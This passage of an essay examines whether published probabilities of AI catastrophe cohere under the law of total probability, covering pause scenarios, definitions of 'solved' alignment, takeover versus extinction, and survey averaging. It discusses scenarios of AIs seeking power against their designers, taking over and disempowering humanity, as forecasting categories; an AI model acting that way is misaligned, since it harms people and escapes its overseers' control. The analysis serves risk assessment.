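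But the 23% may be the imposed-scenario estimate. In that case, the possibility of a pause lowers the overall risk by five points, so a pause must lower the risk by an average of 12.5 points in the worlds where it happens. If those are the safer worlds, with a risk of at most 23% without a pause, then a pause prevents more than half of that risk. That doesn't sound like mostly delay, so the first reading fits Alexander better, though he may not have worked out the figures this closely.

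### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for the distinction. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a barometer, whose low reading is a sign of a storm unless someone squeezed the instrument to produce it. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y after observing x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y after bringing x about. The law of total probability uses P(y | x).

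In the model, the only difference between the two is how to weight the easy and hard worlds:

P(D | pause) = Σ P(D | pause, world) P(world | pause)

P(D | do(pause)) = Σ P(D | pause, world) P(world)

Learning of a pause raises the probability of an easy world from 50% to 75%, but imposing one leaves it at 50%, because the decision to pause then no longer depends on whether the world is easy.

Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, give a similar example with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that it is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on can't infer either from that. They call something a confounder if it triggers an action and also affects the outcome. For example, a patient who vomits after taking a drug may be reacting to the drug or to the illness that led the doctor to prescribe it. In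 the pause model, the confounder is the difficulty of alignment. The second formula adjusts for it in the usual way, by calculating the risk separately for each level of difficulty and then averaging over the levels.

Nobody can work out how much imposing a pause would reduce the risk from the conditional estimates alone. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) ranks questions on three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, and explains that answering a question on one level takes information from that level or a higher one. Suppose another forecaster thinks all worlds are alike, with a 40% chance of a pause and a risk of 8.75% with a pause and 30% without, which also gives a headline figure of 21.5%. Both forecasters pass the check with identical figures, but the first thinks that imposing a pause instead of ruling it out would reduce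 the risk by 12.5 percentage points, and the second thinks the reduction would be 21.25. Anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause needs to know which of them is right. Likewise, the difference between the risks with and without Plan A that Kokotajlo's figures imply may not equal the effect of adopting Plan A.

Pearl also describes an older approach called imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis studied. Imaging moves the probability of each world without a pause to the most similar world that has one, whereas ordinary conditioning discards the worlds without a pause and scales up the rest in proportion. In the model, probability moves from easy worlds to easy worlds and from hard worlds to hard worlds, so the risk is again 12.5%. Pearl objects that the method leaves "most similar" almost entirely undefined. For example, if a country would never agree to a pause without a frightening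 accident, it is unclear whether the most similar world with a pause includes the accident. An imposed-scenario estimate therefore means little unless the forecaster says how the pause came about.

### "If there is a pause" and "if there were a pause"

Philosophers draw a related distinction between two kinds of "if" sentence. *Indicative Conditionals*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the standard example to Ernest Adams. Most people accept the indicative conditional that if Lee Harvey Oswald did not kill John F. Kennedy, somebody else did, because somebody certainly killed Kennedy. They can still reject the subjunctive conditional that if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, somebody else would have, which suggests that another assassin was standing by.

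Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the difference is. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, argues that both sentences express a conditional probability, but from different standpoints. The indicative expresses the speaker's present degree of belief, while the subjunctive usually expresses the speaker's view of how likely the outcome was at some earlier time, such as before the shooting in 1963. Hájek (2014) describes this as a view on which the two kinds of sentence correspond to different conditional probabilities.

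The check needs the indicative kind, the probability of catastrophe if there is in fact a pause. "If there were a pause" often means an imposed one, but the grammar doesn't reliably show which kind a speaker means. Edgington notes that with future events it may make no difference whether a speaker says "if it rains" or "if it were to rain". In the study of cruxes, the researchers had to use participants' written reasoning to distinguish the two kinds. An interviewer could instead ask, "Suppose you read in a reliable newspaper that the US and China have agreed to a pause. What would you then say the risk was?"

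### A headline figure outside both imposed-scenario estimates

A coherent person can even fail the range test if their estimates are for imposed scenarios. Suppose governments pause AI in half of all worlds. In those worlds the risk is 40%, but it would have been 20% without the pause. In the other half they don't pause, and the risk is 40% but would have been 20% with a pause. The overall risk is therefore 40%, which is outside the range of the conditional estimates, because the risk would be 30% if a pause were imposed in every world and also 30% if it were prevented in every world.

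| Half of worlds | What governments do | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pause | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Second | Don't pause | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The headline figure is 40%, and both imposed-scenario estimates are 30%. These beliefs are consistent because the person thinks governments will reliably do the wrong thing. The conditional estimates, which reflect what people would learn from seeing a pause or no pause, are both 40%, so the headline figure passes the proper range test.

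The beliefs aren't absurd, either. Alexander worries that a badly designed pause could let countries that don't take part get ahead, or calm the public without slowing AI much. A pessimist might expect governments to adopt bad pauses and reject good ones. An optimist who expected them to choose correctly every time would have a headline figure of 20%, below both of the estimates for imposed scenarios.

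There is still a limit. Imposing a pause that would have happened anyway changes nothing, so the probability of "pause and catastrophe" can't be higher than the imposed-scenario estimate for a pause. The same is true without a pause. If the two imposed-scenario estimates are a and b, the headline figure P therefore can't be higher than their sum. Applying the same argument to the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives a lower limit:

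a + b − 1 ≤ P ≤ a + b

When both imposed-scenario estimates are 30%, the headline figure can be anything from 0% to 60%. But the person in the previous section said 5% with a slowdown, 40% without one and 50% overall. Those figures are inconsistent even if 5% and 40% are imposed-scenario estimates, because the headline figure could then be at most 45%.

### The chance of a pause if the US asked for one today

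Alexander has also published an imposed-scenario estimate, though it is for a pause rather than a catastrophe. He gives a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a well-designed pause if the US decided today that it wanted one and approached China. He says he is imagining that the Trump administration's attitude "magically" changes, rather than conditioning on the worlds full of warning shots in which it really would change.

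The 15% doesn't contradict his 40% chance of a pause at some time before the point of no return, because it applies only to talks starting today and assumes that nothing else about the world has changed. The two would conflict if the 15% were his overall chance of a pause given that the US wants one. The US can't agree to a pause it doesn't want, so the chance of a pause should be lower than that conditional chance.

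The conditional estimate that corresponds to the 40% is the chance of a pause if the US ever seeks one, for whatever reason. It must be at least 40%, and it must be 67% if the US has a 60% chance of ever seeking a pause, or 80% if the US has a 50% chance. Alexander's reasons for expecting the US to seek a pause are a warning shot, a growing sense that AI is getting too powerful too quickly, or a new government, and the first two might well make China more willing too.

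His other figures show how much the chance of a pause could depend on warning shots. He gives a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return. If a pause had a 15% chance without one, it would need a 65% chance with one to average 40%. The 15% is this report's assumption, borrowed from his estimate for talks today, and a change of government could easily raise it.

Alexander published his estimates on June 11, 2026. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the US and China to pace AI development, but Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that neither country's leader seemed interested. The two governments did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to set up a channel for handling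 AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). A forecaster might reasonably take these steps as a sign that a pause has become more likely, though neither is a pause or a US request for one.

How far that should lower the headline figure depends on which worlds the extra pauses happen in. In the model with easy and hard worlds, suppose the overall chance of a pause rises from 40% to 50%. If the whole increase is in easy worlds, where the chance of a pause rises from 60% to 80%, the headline figure falls by half a point, from 21.5% to 21%. If the whole increase is in hard worlds, where the chance rises from 20% to 40%, the headline figure falls by two points, to 19.5%.

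## What does "if alignment is solved" do to the sum?

People often split the future by whether researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 3% if alignment is solved, 60% if it isn't, and 10% overall. The implied chance of a solution is 0.50/0.57, or 88%. If the same person calls a solution unlikely, they have contradicted themselves, because even an even chance of one would require a headline figure of 31.5%. With a 40% chance of a solution, it would have to be:

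0.40 × 3% + 0.60 × 60% = 37.2%

To keep both the 10% and the 40%, the person would have to cut the risk without a solution from 60% to 14.7%.

The arithmetic is the same as for a slowdown, but it is harder to tell whether the condition has been met, because newspapers would report a slowdown and nobody has settled what would count as solving alignment. People also tend to change what they mean by "catastrophe" partway through the sum, because many think first of AI killing everyone and only later of dictators or wars.

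### What "solved" can mean

| If "solved" means that | Catastrophe could still come from | "Unsolved" would still include safe futures in which |
|---|---|---|
| researchers have a proven method | developers who don't use it, or people who misuse obedient AI | AIs happen to behave well, or nobody builds dangerous ones |
| the AIs in fact behave well | people who misuse them or fight over them | people catch the AIs that misbehave, or nobody builds dangerous ones |
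| things went well | nothing | (there are none) |

If "solved" just means that things went well, then by definition the chance of catastrophe is 0% if alignment is solved and 100% if it isn't. The law of total probability then requires only that the headline figure equal the chance that alignment isn't solved. Someone who puts catastrophe at 10% must put a solution at 90%, whatever they believe about AI, so the check only tests whether the two figures add up to 100%.

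A definition can also determine just one of the two estimates. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, define alignment as the case in which extremely powerful AI systems don't destroy humanity because their goals prevent it. The risk if alignment is solved is then zero, but the risk if it isn't can still be well below 100%, because people might detect and disable the dangerous systems. Changing the 3% to 0% in the example lowers the implied chance that alignment is solved from 88% to 83%.

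The philosopher Carlsmith sets a more technical standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* People must have built superintelligent AI agents, be able to draw safely on the agents' main abilities, and have access to the main benefits of superintelligence. People must also have avoided a "loss of control", in which AIs seek power against their designers' and users' intentions and end up dominating the planet.

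On this definition, "not solved" is much broader than "failed". People could avoid the problem by never building such agents, or handle it by using them only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions. If the person in the example adopts this definition, uses "catastrophe" to mean loss of control, and gives a solution a 40% chance, the other 60% divides into 36 points of failure and 24 points in which people avoid or handle the problem. The chance of catastrophe if alignment is not solved is then 36/60, or 60%. Someone who pictures only failure when asked about "unsolved" would answer 100%.

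A solution in this sense also doesn't guarantee safety. Carlsmith points out that one developer could solve the problem when a rogue AI was already loose elsewhere, or when less careful rivals held most of the power. The 3% therefore has to include later losses of control as well as misuse. The definition doesn't require the AIs to have any particular motives either. In a later exchange, Carlsmith agreed that it seems a bit weird to call alignment solved if the AIs would kill us as soon as they had a decent chance.

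### Mixing two meanings

The 2026 estimates by Robins, the student whose adjusted figures came up earlier, show how much it matters what "alignment is solved" means. If AGI arrives, he sees three ways it could be harmless in itself. Intelligence might bring moral goodness (15%), the AI might not try to conquer anything (25%), or alignment might prove tractable (20%). He treats these as independent, so the chance of at least one is 49%. Even then, he puts the risk at 20%, because people with an aligned superintelligence might not live in peace.

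A reader could count alignment as solved only if the research succeeds, or whenever AI turns out harmless. Robins's other figures then give these conditional estimates:

| "Solved" means | Chance | Risk if solved | Risk if not | Total if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research succeeds | 20% | 20% | 51% | 44% |
| AI is harmless for any reason | 49% | 20% | 68% | 44% |

Both rows give the same total, which becomes 42.2% after allowing for a 5% chance of no AGI. A reader who combined the 20% chance from the top row with the 68% risk from the bottom row would get 58%, and might think Robins had made a 14-point error. That combination is wrong because it counts AIs that are harmless by luck as dangerous.

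The 20% may also be too high for "solved", since Robins claims that the problem is tractable. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that a problem can be solvable without being solved and that people have to keep doing the work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. Someone with that view could think alignment is very likely solvable but unlikely to be solved in time, and only the probability that it is solved in time belongs in the sum.

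### What can go wrong after a solution

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is dangerous if the owner wants something terrible. Separately from the danger of AI acting on its own, Axios lists biological weapons, devastating cyberattacks and attacks on critical infrastructure among the things AI could make easier for people. Carlsmith gives the example of a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. That AI hasn't gone rogue, because it does what its designers intended. An AI general that invades a neighboring country on a dictator's orders hasn't gone rogue either.

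If the cult's AI destroyed humanity, Cappelen and colleagues would instead have to count that as a failure of alignment, because the AI's goals didn't prevent it. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of every possible future and still give different estimates of the risk if alignment is solved, because one counts the cult's AI under "solved" and the other under "unsolved". The weights they give to "solved" and "unsolved" would also differ, but their totals would match.

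In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander considers how a company, a government or a faction within one might align a superintelligence to itself and take power. He finds a corporate coup hard to imagine in detail, since it would take a conspiracy among the chief executive, the alignment staff and the security staff who ought to notice it. He compares it to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill political enemies through medical errors. He finds a government coup scarier, though he thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine, because a secure dictator in a world of plenty would have no reason for brutality except sadism. He also considers that the losers of an AI race might be tempted to launch a nuclear attack on the winners before it was too late.

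How seriously someone takes these routes can determine whether their estimates pass the check. If the person who says 10% overall adopted Robins's 20% for the risk after a solution, their overall figure would be below both conditional estimates, and no probability of a solution could make the figures coherent. Robins's own 17.42% has the same problem, because he adjusted it for superforecasters' opinions but didn't adjust the 20%. With a 95% chance of AGI and at least a 20% risk if it arrives, the total must be at least 19%.

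### "Unsolved and catastrophe" is not the total

With a 40% chance of a solution, the example person gives a 36% probability to "alignment is unsolved and there is a catastrophe". This joint probability, the chance that both things happen, is easy to confuse with the conditional estimate of 60%, which supposes that alignment is unsolved, or with the headline figure of 37.2%, which also includes catastrophes after a solution.

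Reporting 36% as the total does little harm here, because it leaves out only 1.2 points. For Robins, the missing part is 9.3 of 42.2 points. Confusing the joint probability with the conditional estimate causes a larger error. If the person is asked for the risk if alignment isn't solved and answers 36%, a reader will multiply by 60% a second time and get a weighted sum of 22.8%. The misunderstood question alone creates a gap of more than 14 points. Asking "Out of 100 futures in which nobody solves alignment, how many end in catastrophe?" should prevent this confusion.

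The opposite slip is to treat a conditional estimate as though it applied to every future. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that four safeguards fail, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. They imagine an "alignment fan" who gives a 10% chance that scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, 20% that a ban does, 50% that alignment works and 40% that oversight does. The risk is:

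0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 21.6%

The 50% applies only in the 72% of futures where extremely powerful AI exists, so multiplying it by 60% gives a 30% probability within those futures, not overall.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses one blogger's estimates. The blogger gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training then fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that no near miss leads people to shut the AI down, and 80% that it could kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. One reply to the post restates the blogger's view as the claim that most powerful AIs will end up aligned, though they might still cause harm.

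The blogger puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 2.6% from misalignment and about 8% from other uses of AI. If the two don't overlap, the total is about 10.6%. The blogger uses p(doom) for the 2.6% alone, so a reader who took it as the total risk from AI would understate the blogger's estimate by about 8 percentage points. Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI, so it should be compared with the 2.6%, even though it is closer to the 10.6%. Ord's figure is nearly four times the blogger's for that risk.

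### Alexander's 20% and 44%

Alexander's estimates in *My AI Opinions* seem to clearly fail the check. His headline figure is 20%, but he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will be out to destroy humanity and, if they don't destroy it, "an additional 30% chance" that they otherwise permanently curtail human potential. This could happen because the AIs are partly misaligned, because they serve a regime with abhorrent values, or because a nuclear war or a bioweapon intervenes on the way to superintelligence.

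The 30% applies only if the AIs spare humanity, so we have to multiply it by 80% before adding it to the 20%, even though it is described as "additional". We also have to assume that AIs that want to eliminate humanity succeed, which is nearly true by definition because people can no longer stop an AI past the point of no return.

| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminates humanity | 20% | 20% |
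| Human potential is otherwise permanently curtailed | 0.80 × 30% | 24% |
| Neither | 0.80 × 70% | 56% |

The two bad endings total 44%, more than twice the headline figure. The two figures are consistent if the headline figure counts only the top row, as his calling dictatorship "sub-existential" already suggested, and the top row matches it exactly. His small allowance for a possible pause doesn't change this, because he rounds it away.

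The fit isn't perfect, because some of the 24 points may also cover extinction. Alexander's examples include an "omnicidal" bioweapon, which would kill everyone without any AI having that goal. If such weapons accounted for 4 of the 24 points, the chance of extinction from any AI-related cause would be 24%. A nuclear war could also stop AI from reaching the point of no return, and then there would be no "first AIs to cross" it. If such a war had a 5% chance, the 20% in the top row would fall to 19%. Neither correction is large enough to matter for a figure he has rounded to 20%.

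The choice of definition matters much more when people compare Alexander with others. Under Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes anything that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, Alexander's figure is closer to 44% than to 20%. But Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI, so anyone comparing the two would have to exclude the dictatorships and wars that people cause from Alexander's figure.

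Alexander's 30% also includes some risk from AIs that don't want to eliminate humanity but are still partly misaligned. He doesn't divide the 30% by cause, so his risk if alignment is fully solved could be well below it.

### A 50% that doesn't belong in the sum

Alexander also estimates that if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage, there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. The 20% is for the amount of safety work that companies are actually doing.

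Alexander's 50% is a counterfactual, so it gets zero weight in the sum. It describes a world where companies do only what ordinary incentives reward, and he thinks they already do more than that. All the weight goes to the 20%, which matches his headline figure. Treating the two figures as equally likely scenarios would wrongly give 35%. The 50% still shows that he credits the extra safety work with removing 30 points of risk.

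Companies could cut back later, and that would be a proper scenario. If someone gave it a 25% chance and kept both of Alexander's estimates, the total would be 27.5%. But Alexander didn't make either estimate for this purpose. Companies that cut back would still have the results of their earlier research, which should make the risk lower than 50%, though the cut itself would suggest that they would handle a dangerous model badly. And if the 20% already allows for possible cutbacks, the risk without them must be below 20%.

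### Takeover and extinction

A reply in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, another LessWrong post, complains that p(doom) can refer to AI takeover, to human extinction from any cause, to extinction caused by a takeover, or to the loss of all value in the future. The probabilities of these can differ widely. Greenblatt has guessed that an AI takeover would have only about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. He expects about half of the people now alive to die, on average, if AI takes over.

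In 2026, his colleague Buck Shlegeris, who mostly agrees with that guess, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Multiplying the two estimates gives an 8.75% chance of a takeover in the next decade that eventually ends in extinction. The chance of extinction within the decade must be lower, because Greenblatt thinks killing the last survivors might take much longer than killing most people. So the same person could give either 35% or a figure well under 10% as their "probability of doom by 2036", depending on whether doom means takeover or extinction.

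This difference could reconcile the estimates of someone who gives alignment a 40% chance of being solved and puts the risk at 3% if it is solved, 60% if it isn't, and 10% overall. The weighted sum of the two conditional estimates is 37.2%. If those estimates are for takeover, the overall figure is for extinction, and a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the overall figure should be 9.3%. To reach 10%, the person would need to think that about 27% of takeovers end that way. This explanation fails if the 60% is also for extinction, which can be checked by asking them what it refers to.

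Cappelen and colleagues use a different definition, which covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. It excludes AI systems having political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. A peaceful takeover could therefore count as a catastrophe under Shlegeris's definition but as a kind of survival under theirs. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is even harder to match to a definition.

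### If anyone builds it

Some of the highest published figures are conditional estimates rather than headline figures. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. The book's central claim adds the condition that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching program at the University of Texas. Both statements leave open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence.

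*AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) quotes Soares as putting the chance of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. The headline omits that condition, but Soares immediately adds that doom is nearly certain only "if we don't veer off our current path". If someone accepts the 95%, gives the world a 40% chance of changing course and puts the risk at 10% if it does, their overall probability of extinction should be 61%. Someone who accepts the 95% but puts the overall probability at 50% would have to give a change of course at least a 47% chance.

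"If anyone builds it" is also narrower than "if alignment isn't solved", because people might respond to an unsolved problem by not building superintelligence. The person who said 60% could agree with Soares that building it without a solution would be 95% likely to kill everyone. They would only need to think there is a 37% chance that nobody builds it without a solution, assuming there is no risk if nobody does.

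Yudkowsky thinks a bare p(doom) is unhelpful and wants people to give "action-conditional doom", meaning the risk given what people do. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests at least separating the risk if we build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One reply warns that this could also mislead. People will quote the risk with present techniques as a forecast, but it may be far too high, because developers will use the techniques available when they build superintelligence.

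Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI in January 2026 from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If more progress could only reduce the risk, his headline figure for extinction can be at most 8%. Soares and Dalrymple both assume that people go on with roughly today's methods, yet Soares's estimate is at least 95% and Dalrymple's is at most 8%. Because they share that assumption, different views about whether the world will change course can't explain the gap.

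## Can a group's figures break the law when no member does?

A group's figures can break the law even when no member's do, because the law of total probability applies to one person's opinions, and the median or mean of a survey may not match any one person's opinion. Suppose three forecasters divide the possible futures by whether a private company builds the first AGI. The first expects a company to build it and thinks that would be very dangerous. The second expects a government to build it and fears that instead. The third sees little danger either way.

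| Forecaster | Chance that a company is first | Risk if a company is first | Risk otherwise | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| Mean | 50% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 58% |

Each forecaster's figures are coherent. The first one's headline figure, for example, is 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 10% = 82%. Yet the median headline figure is 72 percentage points above both median conditional estimates, because a different pair of forecasters determines each median. One pair says 10% in the first risk column, another pair says 10% in the second, and the remaining pair says 82% overall.

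The means fail the range test too, by 21.3 points. The reason is that the people who expect a scenario are also the ones who fear it. Let w be a person's weight on the first scenario, and p₁ and p₂ their conditional estimates for the first and second. With bars for averages across people:

mean headline figure = w̄ p̄₁ + (1 − w̄) p̄₂ + cov(w, p₁ − p₂)

The last term is a covariance. To calculate it, we multiply each person's distance from the average weight by their distance from the average difference between the two risks, then average the products. The first forecaster is 40 points above the average weight and 80 points above the average difference, which gives 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. The second is below the two averages by the same amounts, which also gives 0.32, and the third gives zero. The average is 0.213, which equals the gap.

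If everyone agrees on the weights, or everyone thinks the scenario makes the same difference to the risk, the covariance is zero and the means satisfy the law. Medians can break the law even then. Suppose all three forecasters give a company a 50% chance of being first, and their pairs of conditional estimates are 60% and 10%, 10% and 60%, and 10% and 10%. The median conditional estimates are both 10%, so the law would give a headline figure of 10%. But the forecasters' headline figures are 35%, 35% and 10%, with a median of 35%.

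To get averages that obey the law, we can count each person's conditional estimate in proportion to the weight they give the scenario. In the original example, the group's risk if a company is first becomes:

(0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 10% + 0.50 × 10%) / (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.50) = 58%

The risk otherwise also comes to 58%, which matches the mean headline figure. The plain average of 36.7% was too low because it gave equal weight to the second forecaster, who thinks a company has only a 10% chance of being first.

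A group's average figures can also obey the law when no member's figures do. Suppose two people both put the probability of catastrophe at 5% with a slowdown and 40% without one, and give a slowdown an even chance. Each person's overall probability should then be 22.5%, but one says 10% and the other says 35%. They are off by 12.5 points in opposite directions, so their mean is 22.5%. The check therefore has to be done on each respondent's figures before averaging.

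### Medians from different surveys

A reader could easily misinterpret the medians from Lifland's 2022 poll. The poll drew 40 to 43 votes for each of its five arrival periods, and the median risks, from the earliest period to the latest, were 87%, 74.5%, 65%, 46% and 34%. These average 49% with Lifland's own weights and 65% with the earlier timelines used above. Neither average estimates the respondents' median headline figure, because respondents gave no weights or headline figures. The five medians also don't come from exactly the same people. Three of the most optimistic respondents skipped the first period, and Kokotajlo's votes appear under two usernames.

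In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The 25% is lower than all five medians from Lifland's poll, but this doesn't show that the field failed the range test, because the two groups contain different people, who answered more than three years apart, and Lifland's question had no end date. Even if the same people had answered both questions on the same day, the summit median could have been lower than the other five without anyone making a mistake.

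The summit's mean is nine points above its median because the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with nine people at 70% or more. The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

Attendees who expected AGI later tended to give lower risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). A link between timelines and risk can create a gap between the means, but the gap is often small. Suppose half of a group gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, and puts the risk at 50% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. The other half gives it a 20% chance, with risks of 20% and 10%. The headline figures are 46% and 12%, for a mean of 29%, while the average weights and conditional estimates give 27.5%.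 The gap is only 1.5 points because the first half is more pessimistic about both scenarios, so the two halves differ much less over how much early arrival adds to the risk (20 points for the first half and 10 for the second).

### One survey with several wordings

The same problem can arise within a single survey if different respondents see different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey had several questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) analyzes the 1,321 answers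 to that wording. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. So the median was at least 10% with one wording and below 10% with another. A reader might therefore find a higher median for one route to extinction than for extinction by any route. One person who gave both figures would be contradicting themselves, since a part can't be more likely than the whole, but the medians of two different groups can differ this way without anyone contradicting themselves.

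Some of the questions were also conditional. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that they asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already fear extinction. Whatever effect that had on the answers, an estimate that assumes such machines will arrive can't be used as a headline figure, and one group's conditional estimate doesn't limit another group's total.

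Combining figures from different groups in this way can be misleading. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean estimate of 50.5% before an event at Harvard, with the median answer in the 40–60% band. The question was adapted from one on which AI researchers gave a median of 5%, but it added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, which seems to make it conditional on nobody holding AI back. A person who gave 5% overall and 50% for unimpeded development could give unimpeded development at most a 10% chance. But the 5% comes from AI researchers and the 50% from people who chose to attend an event about AI risk, so the implied 10% doesn't represent anyone's opinion.

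Some differences between groups are a problem, though. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047, but of the second only by 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend.

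Respondents who saw only one of the questions did not contradict themselves. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Many of the researchers would probably have given conflicting answers if they had seen both questions and not noticed how closely related the questions were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

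### Averaging over your own uncertainty

One person can face a similar choice of averages. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that we live in a world where the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 50% chance that we live in one where it is 50%. The two worlds form a partition, so the law leaves no choice:

0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 50% = 25.5%

The geometric mean multiplies the two risks and takes the square root. It gives √(0.01 × 0.50), or 7.1%, which isn't this person's probability of catastrophe. The same method puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at √(0.99 × 0.50), or 70.4%, so the two probabilities add up to only about 77%.

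Taking the geometric mean of the odds makes the probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it add up to 100%, but it doesn't fix the main problem. The odds of catastrophe are 1 to 99 in the safe world and 1 to 1 in the dangerous one. Their geometric mean is about 0.10 to 1, or a probability of 9.1%, which is still 16.4 points below the probability implied by the person's own figures.

The wrong average can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance, which makes the same bet look like an average loss of $11.

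### "Dissolving AI Risk"

A 2022 essay, "Dissolving AI Risk", put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, arguing that means are misleading when people are very unsure of their figures. It was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk at 15% and had given 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its plans. All three figures are conditional on AGI being invented, so they are not headline figures.

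The essay's author, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 readers of a blog and two online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probability of six steps toward catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's 2021 model. The steps included alignment being hard and AI systems gaining enough power to disempower nearly everyone, and later steps depended on earlier ones.

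The author then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each was the product of six answers, one per step, with a respondent chosen at random separately for each step.

Most of the products were low because one low answer lowers a product more than one high answer can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the result to 0.8%, but changing it to 100% raises the result only to 7.8%. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

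The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across these forecasts. Their arithmetic mean is 9.65%, six times as high. If each forecast represents an equally likely world we might live in, the law requires the overall risk to be 9.65%. Without calculating an average, one reader showed that 1.6% was impossible on that interpretation. The essay gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world with a risk above 35%, so the overall risk must be at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%.

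The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. The essay repeats Scott Alexander's illustration of that paper, in which God flips a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilizations or none. The average is 5 billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising, because it had a 50% chance. The average is misleading there because it is a number of civilizations, and the question was how likely it is that any exist. In the AI case, the numbers being averaged are already probabilities of catastrophe, so their mean is the probability we want.

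The author replied that neither average was right in principle and that both only summarized the full distribution, which was the essay's real subject. The author had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, but agreed that the choice of average largely decided whether the essay should change the Future Fund's betting odds. The reply supports the claim that many of the simulated worlds are fairly safe, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as an overall estimate. A person can consistently think the risk is more likely than not below 3% and still have an overall estimate of 9.65%.

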